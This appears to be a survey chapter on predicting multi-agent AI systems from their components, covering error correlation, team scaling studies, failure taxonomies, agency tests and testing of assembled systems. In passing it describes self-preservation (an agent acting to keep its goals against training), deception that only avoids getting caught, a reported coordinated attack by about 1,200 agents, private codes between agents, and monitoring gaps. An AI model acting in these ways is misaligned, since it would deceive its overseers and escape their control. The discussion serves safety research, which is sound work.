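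Freezing the models rules out the cycles and collapses of joint training, but the system can still be hard to predict, partly because each part's inputs now come from other parts. A worker that does well on questions written by people gets its questions from the planner instead. If the planner leaves out a detail, the worker may correctly answer a different question from the one intended.

The other reason is that errors are correlated, especially between copies of one model. Suppose a worker gets 20% of its answers wrong, and a checker accepts every correct answer and caught 90% of mistakes when tested separately. An engineer would expect 2% of all answers to be undetected mistakes. But if the checker is a copy of the worker and misses 70% of the worker's mistakes, the figure is 14%.

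### A majority vote among three models

Suppose three models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and the system gives the answer that at least two of them agree on. (Each question has two possible answers.) If their errors are independent, the vote is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

Other patterns of error give different results, although each model's accuracy stays at 80%.

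| Pattern of errors | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| No two models ever err on the same question | 100% |
| Errors are independent | 89.6% |
| All three err on the same questions | 80% |
| Errors always come in pairs | 70% |

The vote's accuracy cannot fall below 70%, however the models' errors overlap. On 100 questions the models give 60 wrong answers in total, and the vote fails only on questions that at least two models get wrong, so it fails on at most 30.

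Testing the models in pairs narrows the range of possible accuracies for the vote but doesn't determine the exact figure. If every pair errs together on 4% of questions, exactly as independence predicts, the vote can still be right anywhere from 88% to 96% of the time, depending on how often all three err together. An engineer needs all three models' answers to the same questions to predict the vote exactly. These are easy to collect here because, unlike in most agent teams, no model's answer changes what another model receives.

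### When teams of agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams under controlled conditions. The latest version covers 260 configurations, each of which combines a model, a team design and a benchmark. The main experiments used nine models:

- OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano
- Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro
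- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5

Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator spends up to five rounds assigning work to three agents and checking it. In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its agents can also send each other some messages directly.

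All designs used the same tools, task prompts and average budget of 4,800 tokens (pieces of words) per task, so each agent in a team had fewer tokens than an agent working alone. The table gives average success rates.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | about 55%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | about 21%, independent |
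| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | about 56%, independent |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, centralised |

Across all benchmarks and team designs, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent on average, but results ranged from an 81% improvement to a 70% decline. The finance and crafting results differ because the finance work can be usefully divided among agents. In a merger analysis, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings, and an orchestrator can combine the findings. To craft a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and makes the wall. A team given this task assigned one agent to the recipe and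 another to the inventory, although the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. The extra messages used up tokens that the agents needed for planning.

Kim and colleagues also concluded that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On the software and terminal benchmarks, this rule held in 15 of 16 cases if we compare the single agent with the best of the four teams. The exception was GPT-5, which succeeded on 65% of the software tasks alone and 70% in a decentralised team. However, each of these rates comes from only 20 tasks, and the same cases helped to set the threshold.

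Mixing models produced results that nobody could have predicted from the models' separate scores. On the web benchmark, a centralised team with Gemini 2.5 Pro as orchestrator and GPT-5 as the workers succeeded 17% of the time, 20 percentage points below a comparable team built from one strong model. A debate among two copies of GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-5 nano reached 56%, against 50% for three copies of GPT-5. The six-point gain may be noise on 100 tasks, but the 20-point loss is probably real.

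### Error amplification

The best-known figure from the study is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised teams. Kim and colleagues estimated these factors from the tokens in the agents' transcripts, to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how often teams fail. In the study's summary of success rates, independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, on 63.0% of tasks compared with 53.4%.

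Single agents lost track of an earlier fact in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams, which suggests that the orchestrator catches many of these omissions. But agents in teams also misread each other's messages or disagreed about who should do what. These coordination failures occurred in 1.8% of cases for centralised teams and 12.4% for hybrid ones. Tests of a single agent could not have found them, because they occur only when agents communicate.

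### What goes wrong in agent teams

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified the ways that teams of agents fail. With six expert annotators, they analysed transcripts from more than 200 tasks across seven popular frameworks for building such teams. The annotators developed the categories from the transcripts instead of starting with a fixed list, which produced a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Agreement between annotators was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The latest version covers 1,642 transcripts.

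The shares below come from the earlier edition, as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports them.

| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | An agent disobeys the task instructions or its assigned role | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores another's input, withholds information or fails to ask for clarification | 36.9% |
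| Verification | The team stops too early, or a checker approves a wrong result | 21.3% |

Testing each agent alone would miss a large share of the observed failures, because those in the second group arise between agents. The figures are shares of observed failures, so they don't measure how likely a new system is to fail.

Some failures between agents are simple formatting errors. *MASLab* (2025) examined a team-building method called AgentVerse, in which a model must first list a set number of agents in a prescribed format. With a mid-sized open model, more than half of the failures on two of three datasets were format errors that kept the team from producing an answer. *MASLab* chose this case because it was an outlier, but it found similar errors in other methods. A contract that specified the format, and a program that enforced it, would prevent these errors.

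Other failures look like success until the outcome is known. In forecasting experiments described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that criticised each other's forecasts talked a minority out of a correct view. In a chain of agents, the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The paper concludes that engineers could probably predict such failures from a team's design. That seems plausible for broad tendencies, but the evidence is a few case studies, which the paper matched to the taxonomy after the fact.

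The taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues may also miss failures in new kinds of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep private information. It identified five kinds of failure in finding and delegating to other agents, two of which had no counterpart in the taxonomy. In one of these, a team never discovers that another agent has the capability it needs.

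### What aggregation can add

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) works out when combining outputs from several copies of the same model can achieve more than one good prompt could. In the paper's framework, a prompt can specify each copy's goal only in broad terms, and the model is limited in what it can produce. An output is elicitable if some prompt makes it the copy's best choice.

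Suppose a designer wants a reading list in which half the papers are purely about economics and half purely about machine learning. She can ask only for relevance to each field, and a paper that combines them counts 0.6 towards each. The list she wants scores 0.5 for each field. A list of only mixed papers scores 0.6 for each, so a single copy of the model will never return hers. She can get it by asking one copy for economics and another for machine learning, then taking half of each list. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan call this support expansion, because the combined output contains kinds of content that the separate outputs lack.

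Aggregation can also remove unwanted content. If a model can't write anything useful without adding an equal amount of error, no prompt will make it produce error-free text. But if one copy makes error A and another makes error B, keeping only what their outputs share leaves the useful part. This is feasibility expansion, because the model couldn't produce the result on its own. If both copies make the same error, it stays in the result, as it does in the majority vote.

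The remaining mechanism, binding set contraction, applies when the model could produce the clean text but no prompt makes it do so. If padding raises the requested qualities more than useful content does, and the model can't write more padding than useful content, each copy of the model adds as much padding as this limit allows. If two prompts lead to different kinds of padding, keeping only what their outputs share removes both kinds.

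The main theorem is that aggregation can extend what a designer can elicit only through these mechanisms. The combined output must either be outside the model's limits (feasibility expansion) or differ from every separate output through support expansion or binding set contraction. Otherwise, combining outputs gains nothing, however crude the designer's prompts are. Feasibility expansion always makes a new output available, but the other two mechanisms may not. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan also give a stricter condition that is necessary and sufficient.

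An engineer could use this result to rule out some designs without running them, but she would need to know the model's limits and how it interprets prompts. The theory assumes that every copy finds the best output for its prompt and that the copies don't influence each other. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan built working examples of all three mechanisms in a toy task with GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini. The examples show that the mechanisms occur in real models, but not how often a typical team benefits from them.

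### Coherent parts that contradict each other

Combining agents that estimate probabilities can create a contradiction that no single agent contains. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of four specialists who each estimate the chance that the largest US IPO by an AI start-up in 2026 will come from a particular sector. The four sectors cover all possibilities, so the probabilities should add up to 1. No specialist knew this, and their estimates added up to 2.50.

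Such numbers are costly to anyone who bets on them. If an agent gives both a Republican and a Democratic victory a probability of 0.6, another bettor can sell it a bet on each party for a total of 1.20 and pay out only 1, whichever party wins. Bettors call this a Dutch book.

Kotawala measures the contradiction by the distance from the combined list of probabilities $r$ to the nearest coherent list $\Pi^*(r)$:

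$$\varepsilon^* = \|r - \Pi^*(r)\|_2$$

For the four specialists, spreading the excess of 1.5 evenly over four numbers gives $1.5/\sqrt{4} = 0.75$. In Kotawala's measure, the bettor's guaranteed profit on $m$ questions is at most $\sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon^*$, which is 1.5 here and 0.2 in the election example.

The central theorem covers systems in which one component answers each question and a program merely collects the answers. Coherent components then guarantee a coherent whole if and only if no logical constraint links questions that belong to different components. This resembles Spera's theorem on capabilities, and the proof is similarly short. Kotawala goes further by predicting how large the contradiction will be. If the probabilities must add up to a fixed total and the system assigns each question to a random component, then

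$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\varepsilon^*)^2\big] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m D_j$$

where $D_j$ is the variance of the components' answers to question $j$. The more the components disagree, the larger the expected contradiction.

He tested the theory on 1,876 groups of linked questions with four language models. Depending on the type of link, between 33% and 94% of the groups were incoherent. The predicted size was within 7% of the measured size for three of the four types. For the fourth type, in which one event is the combination of two others, the measured size was 0.83 times the prediction.

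This successfully and quantitatively predicts a joint property from the parts, but it requires every model to answer every question, which is the work that the division into specialists was meant to avoid. An engineer who has all those answers can simply average them, and the average of coherent lists is always coherent.

An easier repair is to replace the combined list with the nearest coherent one. If the true probabilities satisfy the assumed constraints, this reduces the squared error by at least $(\varepsilon^*)^2$. If the constraints are wrong, it can make the forecast worse. Kotawala also tried giving the models search results, telling them how the questions were linked, and asking another model to combine the answers. Each either failed or made the problem worse.

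The practical effect of incoherence depends on how the probabilities are used. On 1,770 bets with known outcomes, incoherence caused a loss of 0.115 nats per bet (a logarithmic measure) when bettors used the probabilities as given, but only 0.006 when they first made the probabilities coherent themselves.

### Training the team together

All of these results describe frozen models. If developers train a team's members on their joint success, each member's score is even less useful for predicting the team's performance. In the majority-vote example, training could raise the vote's accuracy from 80% to 100% by moving the models' errors to different questions, while each model still answered 80% of them correctly. The models would also stop being interchangeable. If someone replaced one model with a second copy of another, the two copies would always outvote the third model, and accuracy would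 fall back to 80%.

Joint training also brings back the problems of co-trained networks. For example, agents rewarded only for the team's result may develop private codes, as the two generators in CycleGAN did.

Training language models for teamwork has so far had modest measured effects. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trained three small open models to collaborate and compared their conversations before and after training. Another language model classified the failures in each conversation using the taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues. The share of conversations with a coordination failure fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, and the share with a verification failure from 58.8% to 53.5%. Failures of specification and design stayed at 88%. Training can change how models respond to each other, but it apparently did little to fix problems in how the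 designers had set up the task.

### Prediction or interpolation

To predict new systems as well as describe those they had tested, Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that estimates a configuration's success rate from 19 terms, including the model's score on general tests, the number of tools and several measures of coordination. On configurations held out from the fitting, it explained 37.3% of the variation in success rates. A formula with only the model's score, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%. The full formula also has the highest AIC of the four formulas compared, at $-236.3$, although the paper presents it as the best by that measure. AIC penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better.

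The coordination measures add so little partly because Kim and colleagues used one value of each per team design, whatever the model or task. The values therefore identify the design but contain no information about how a particular team coordinates. To apply the formula to a new design, an engineer would first have to build the team and measure it.

The 45% threshold also comes from this formula and is less secure than it appears. All 260 configurations come from just six benchmarks, and when Kim and colleagues account for this, the term that makes teams less useful at high baselines is no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.105$). They call this saturation their most robust finding, but the term that stays significant is the single agent's score, which shows only that tasks on which one agent does well tend to be easier for teams too.

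The formula is better at ranking designs than at predicting success rates. It picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a formula based on the model's capability alone. Kim and Liu (2026) described this as success on "87% of unseen tasks" in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a blog post about an earlier version with 180 configurations. The later paper's claim is narrower, since the held-out configurations came from benchmarks the formula had already been fitted to. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting success rates on a benchmark left out of the fitting is difficult.

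A harder test used three newer models on the web benchmark. All three had the same score on general tests, so the formula made the same predictions for each. That score was slightly above the range used to fit the formula.

| Design | Predicted | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.1% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41.3% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
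| Centralised | 48.0% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralised | 49.6% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56.0% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The formula ranked the hybrid team first every time, but that team was never the best. The average error was 7.7 percentage points. Guessing 42% for all fifteen cases would have given an average error of 4.6 points, though that number could be chosen only after seeing the results. The predictions for centralised teams were off by only about one point on average, but an engineer could not have known from the formula that they were more reliable than the predictions for hybrid teams.

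Extrapolating to larger teams is also risky. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns needed by teams of up to four agents, and concluded that under a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left for reasoning. Yet when they tried up to nine agents on one benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. That study measured token use rather than success, so it doesn't refute the curve, but the best team size clearly varies with the model and the task.

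The evidence so far suggests that fitted laws for agent teams mostly interpolate among tested combinations. Gao and colleagues' law for best-of-$n$ sampling worked far outside its original data, but only the amount of search changed, while the policy and reward model stayed the same. A new agent team may differ in its models, tasks, tools and messages at once. The fitted laws for teams can help an engineer choose which designs to try first, but she still has to run those designs on a sample of the real task.

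## What multi-component systems mean for analysing advanced AI agents

Besides an advanced agent's success rate, an engineer may want to predict what the agent will try to achieve in an untested situation. A common approach is to attribute a goal to the agent and work out which actions serve it. If the agent has several components, each with its own loss, it isn't obvious which of them has the goal, or whether any of them does.

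### A causal test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock blocking a pipe is not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

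Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it will start going left. It will also start going left if the ice gets so slippery that it slips three times in four.

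The mouse adapts to both changes, so a further experiment is needed to separate its goal from its means. The experimenter makes the chance of cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. The cheese counts as the goal because the model includes nothing that the cheese could be a means to.

Kenton and colleagues turned these experiments into an algorithm that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither, and groups decisions and goals into agents. They proved that the labels are correct under several assumptions. The most demanding are that every agent responds optimally to every change and that separate agents have separate goals. If a person and a robot assistant share one goal, the algorithm wrongly treats them as a single agent.

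### The goals of an actor and a critic

In the paper's actor-critic example, each episode has one step, in which the action affects the state and the state determines the reward. The actor's objective is again to get a high estimate from the critic, and the critic's is to keep its squared error small.

Suppose an engineer changes the environment so that a different action yields the most reward. If she holds the critic fixed, the actor does not adapt, because its objective depends only on the critic's output. If the critic can learn, its estimates change and the actor adapts to them. The algorithm therefore finds two agents, and neither has the reward as its goal.

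A coarser model leaves out the critic's estimates and keeps only the action, the state and the reward. It contains a single agent, which influences the state to obtain reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models, since what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. But they reject a model that includes the critic's estimates and treats the actor as a fixed mechanism. Someone analysing that model would conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although the trained pair influences both to get more reward.

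The coarse model can also be wrong. In the earlier task with rewards of 1 and 5, a critic that underrated the better action had no error, because the actor never took that action. If the better action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, an accurate critic has a squared error of 25 every time the actor takes it. A critic that responded optimally, as the proof assumes, would underrate that action and steer the actor away from the higher average reward. Ordinary critic updates avoid this because they ignore the critic's influence on the actor's choice. Whether the pair pursues reward therefore depends on how the critic learns, which neither model includes.

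Whether a system is an agent by this definition also depends on whether its training counts as part of it. A trained reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent on its own, because its frozen weights can't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. The policy and its training process together are an agent. Similarly, a thermostat would keep running as before if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, but designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. A frozen language model that reads the results of its actions and changes its plan can still count as an agent, because its prompt and memory change even though its weights don't.

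To apply the algorithm, an experimenter must be able to change every variable in the model, which is rarely possible with a deployed system. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, wrote in a comment on zac_kenton's forum post presenting it that the work's main value is conceptual clarification and that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist.

### What an observer can infer from behaviour

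In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how well someone who has watched an agent in one setting can predict its choices in another. They assumed that the agent always picks the action it expects to work best, that its expectations about its actions are exactly correct in the first setting, and that the observer can see how well each action worked.

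In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of the patients are at level 1. Among these, B works for everyone and A for half. The AI then has to treat patients who take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The observer can't infer from the level 1 results that it will choose B, because 60% of these patients would be at level 0 without the drug, and nobody has seen how such patients respond to either treatment at level 1. The AI's internal model may contain any expectation about them. The table shows two models that both reproduce the training data exactly.

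| | Success with A | Success with B | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

For two treatments, their main theorem reduces to a simple condition. Let $\pi$ be the share of training patients at level 1, and let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the success rates among them. The observer can be certain that the AI will choose B only if

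$$\pi s_B > \pi s_A + (1 - \pi)$$

The right-hand side covers the worst case, in which the AI predicts that A will work for all the other patients and B for none of them. The inequality fails in the example, because 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6. For it to hold with the same success rates, more than two thirds of the training patients would have to be at level 1.

When the agent has more actions to choose from, the observer may be able to rule out some of them without knowing which one the agent will take. That can be enough for safety if the dangerous actions are ruled out.

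Weaker assumptions make the prediction less certain. The next table gives the range of possible differences between the success the AI expects from B and from A. We can predict the AI's choice with certainty only if the range excludes zero.

| What the observer knows | Expected success of B minus that of A |
|---|---|
| The AI's expectations about the training setting are exactly right | −0.40 to 0.80 |
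| They may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own measure of health, which is at least 90% likely to count a successful treatment as a success | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Blood pressure will follow different rules, but the observer doesn't know which | −1 to 1 |

Behaviour also can't show whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient from a different group would have done equally well. It does limit how much harm the AI can believe it causes. In the training setting, between 0% and 40% of patients could be people whom A would have helped and B does not. (These are the standard limits. The paper's printed formula must contain a mistake, because it makes harm certain when both treatments always work.)

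Observing the agent in more settings narrows the range. Richens and Everitt showed in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent which does well under a wide enough variety of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Their proof recovers this model from the agent's choices by mixing two settings and finding the proportion at which the choice changes. Suppose action A is better than action B by 0.3 in a known setting, and the agent switches to B once three quarters of the cases come from an unknown setting. B must then be better by 0.1 in the unknown setting, since $0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.25 \times 0.3$. This doesn't contradict Bellot and colleagues, because the proof requires observing the agent in the altered settings.

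If the world model is a separate component, an engineer can also test it directly. She can set every patient's blood pressure to level 1 in the model and compare the two treatments. This works only if the model represents blood pressure in a form she can find, and a value-equivalent model doesn't have to represent it at all.

### A learned world model with a learned value function

In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes describes an advanced agent with a separate world model. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like those of people. The world model predicts the outcomes of plans, a value function rates those outcomes, and a planner looks for plans with high ratings. All three keep learning while the agent is in use. A separate reward function provides the training signal for the value function. Byrnes considers this design likely because it extends systems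 such as MuZero and because he thinks the human brain works similarly.

The agent's plans depend on its value function, so the agent's goal is in the value function, even though the programmers specified the reward function. Byrnes argues that the two functions will always differ because they have different inputs. The reward function might receive only the state of a button, while the value function receives concepts from the world model. The value function can therefore rate ideas, such as an infinite universe, for which the reward function has no signal.

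The reward history is also consistent with several goals. If an agent receives a penalty every time someone catches it lying, the history fits equally well with a value function that assigns low value to lying and one that assigns low value to getting caught. This is the same ambiguity as in the two medical models, but in the agent's values instead of its beliefs.

A change in the world model can also change the agent's goal. Suppose the agent's goal is to do what its programmer wants, and its world model first represents her as having one consistent set of wishes. If the model later comes to represent her wishes as conflicting, the goal no longer has a clear meaning, even though the reward function hasn't changed. Tests of the value function with the old world model would not have covered this case.

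One reply is that continued learning should correct these errors, as it does in Dreamer, where the policy's mistakes produce the data that improve the model. Byrnes accepts that the value function may sometimes approach the reward function, especially when the reward function is simple, but he doubts that it will do so reliably. An agent that understands its own training may act to preserve its current goals, much as people leave their phones in another room to stay productive. Neither side has measurements from an agent of this kind. Most language-model agents don't fit the design closely because their weights are frozen, though a memory that persists between tasks brings them somewhat closer to it.

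### Bounded services instead of one agent

Byrnes starts from a single agent with goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that such pictures come from an idealised model of human decision makers. He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services. Summarising the idea in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, Lee (2021) writes that a service delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

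In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler argues that AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that services can automate, including the task of building better services. Technology can then improve itself, and a new service can be developed for any new task. He concludes that the collection of services is general, even though no single service is. Agents may still exist, but Drexler calls them "a class of service-providing products" and denies that progress requires them, in a passage quoted in the reference article *Comprehensive AI services*.

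One safety advantage of this arrangement is that each service has a limited job. A translation service with a fixed text, budget and deadline has little use for extra money or computers. However, a program that calls a bounded planner and a bounded worker in a loop can run for as long as someone pays for it. Customers also have reasons to want open-ended agents. A business owner may prefer one agent that finds ways to earn money over a catalogue of services she has to combine herself.

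Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of agency suggests a more basic objection to Drexler's argument. If automated development replaces services whenever they stop producing the desired result, the collection of services adapts to changes in the effects of its actions. By this definition, the collection and its development process could together be an agent, as the thermostat and its designers are. Drexler's argument is more convincing if people decide which services to build and what each is for, because the goal is then largely theirs.

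### General ability from many agents

Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, also expect that generality may come from a collection, in their case of agents. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. The agents might act as one group, as people do in a corporation, or interact through a market, where prices combine information that no single trader has. Testing each agent separately would reveal no general intelligence, even if the group could do almost any task.

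The controlled comparisons by Kim and colleagues are evidence that this won't happen automatically. Their agent teams did slightly worse than single agents on average. But those teams were small and had fixed budgets, so the results are weak evidence about large groups that can keep working for days. A single more capable model may also become general before any patchwork does.

The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows that many agents can coordinate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, describes a coordinated attack by OpenAI agents that lasted several days. Greenblatt's summary (2026) puts the number of agents communicating with each other at about 1,200.

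Monitoring each agent may not reveal a patchwork as it forms. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for economies of AI agents, acknowledges that its design monitors individual agents and pairs but doesn't analyse the whole network for groups that are becoming more capable together. As with the majority vote among three models, data on every pair may not determine what the group will do. The paper also warns that safety certification could make agents slower and more expensive, so less safe agents might outcompete certified ones.

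### Whether aligned components make an aligned system

An agent is aligned if it tries to do what the people responsible for it want. In online discussions, AI safety researchers disagree about whether a network of aligned agents is itself aligned. The sceptics point out that other properties don't carry over from the parts to the whole. An engineer can understand every transistor in a computer without understanding the neural network that runs on it, and every logic gate works correctly even when the computer is running a malicious program.

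The best reply is that agents, unlike gates, can consider the system they belong to. If every agent wants the whole system to do what people want, and can predict how its own actions affect that system, it will avoid actions that make the system misbehave. The sceptics accept this for very capable agents, but not for components that see only a small part of the task, such as workers in a large organisation, or models that each receive one fragment of a problem to make their work easier to check. Smaller fragments are easier to check individually, but more of the system's behaviour then depends on how they fit together.

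Even capable agents with the same goal can settle on a poor outcome. Suppose two agents each choose between two procedures. The shared result is worth 10 if both use the first, 5 if both use the second, and 0 if they differ. If both use the second, neither can improve the result by switching alone. They can switch together if they can communicate and trust each other's messages.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the connections between components. More optimistic researchers expect small networks with clear interfaces to behave well, and those who propose large hierarchies of assistants often rely on ordinary language as the interface. Sceptics consider language too imprecise. The failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded between agents support the sceptics' concern, though those agents were far less capable than the ones the optimists have in mind. A contract can make an interface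 more precise, but only for requirements that someone has thought to write down.

### Testing the assembled system

Component tests can still rule out bad designs with little effort. An agent inherits the weaknesses of its language model, so a model that often invents facts is a poor choice for a system that depends on accurate reports, unless other parts catch the mistakes. Component tests can also check whether each part meets its specification and help engineers find the source of a failure they have already seen in the whole system.

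In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) explain why such tests aren't enough to justify putting a system into use. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, all of which agents weaken. The case for using a system needs a claim about what it will do, evidence from tests, and an argument that connects the two. They consider the argument the weakest part for agents, because the system in use may differ from the one that passed the test.

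An agent may choose its tools or add other agents while it runs. If a tester runs one combination 300 times without a failure, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but only for that combination. If the agent can choose any two of 20 tools, there are 190 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 57,000 runs. If its operators allow only five of these combinations, 1,500 runs are enough.

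An agent that stores information from earlier tasks may behave differently a month after its test, even if nobody has updated it. In a team of agents, two outputs that are each acceptable on their own can conflict. Human operators are also part of the system, and when agents delegate work to each other quickly, the operators have less time to notice a mistake before it has consequences.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the existing evidence can't support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They think four narrower kinds of claim are possible, if the methods for testing them mature:

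- The system works within a defined range of tasks and conditions.
- Its whole sequence of steps is correct, including its use of tools, and not only its final answer.
- A program enforces certain limits while the system runs.
- Its results vary between repeated runs by a known amount.

The third kind is especially useful for assembled systems because it doesn't require predicting what the components will do. For example, a filter that reliably blocked confidential text in outgoing emails would stop the file reader and the email agent from leaking files, however they worked together. For risks that engineers can't settle before use, Richard and colleagues recommend monitoring the system in operation, setting conditions under which old test results expire, and making a specific person or body responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

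Testing the assembled system also requires access to all of it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. In the first, one organisation controls all the agents and can test them together. In the second, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, so a full test needs their cooperation. In the third, an organisation's agents interact with unknown parties' agents on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. No organisation can assemble this complete system in advance. Each can test its own agents against simulated ones, but it can't know how well the simulation matches the agents they will meet. One option the report considers here is to restrict what an organisation's own agents may do.
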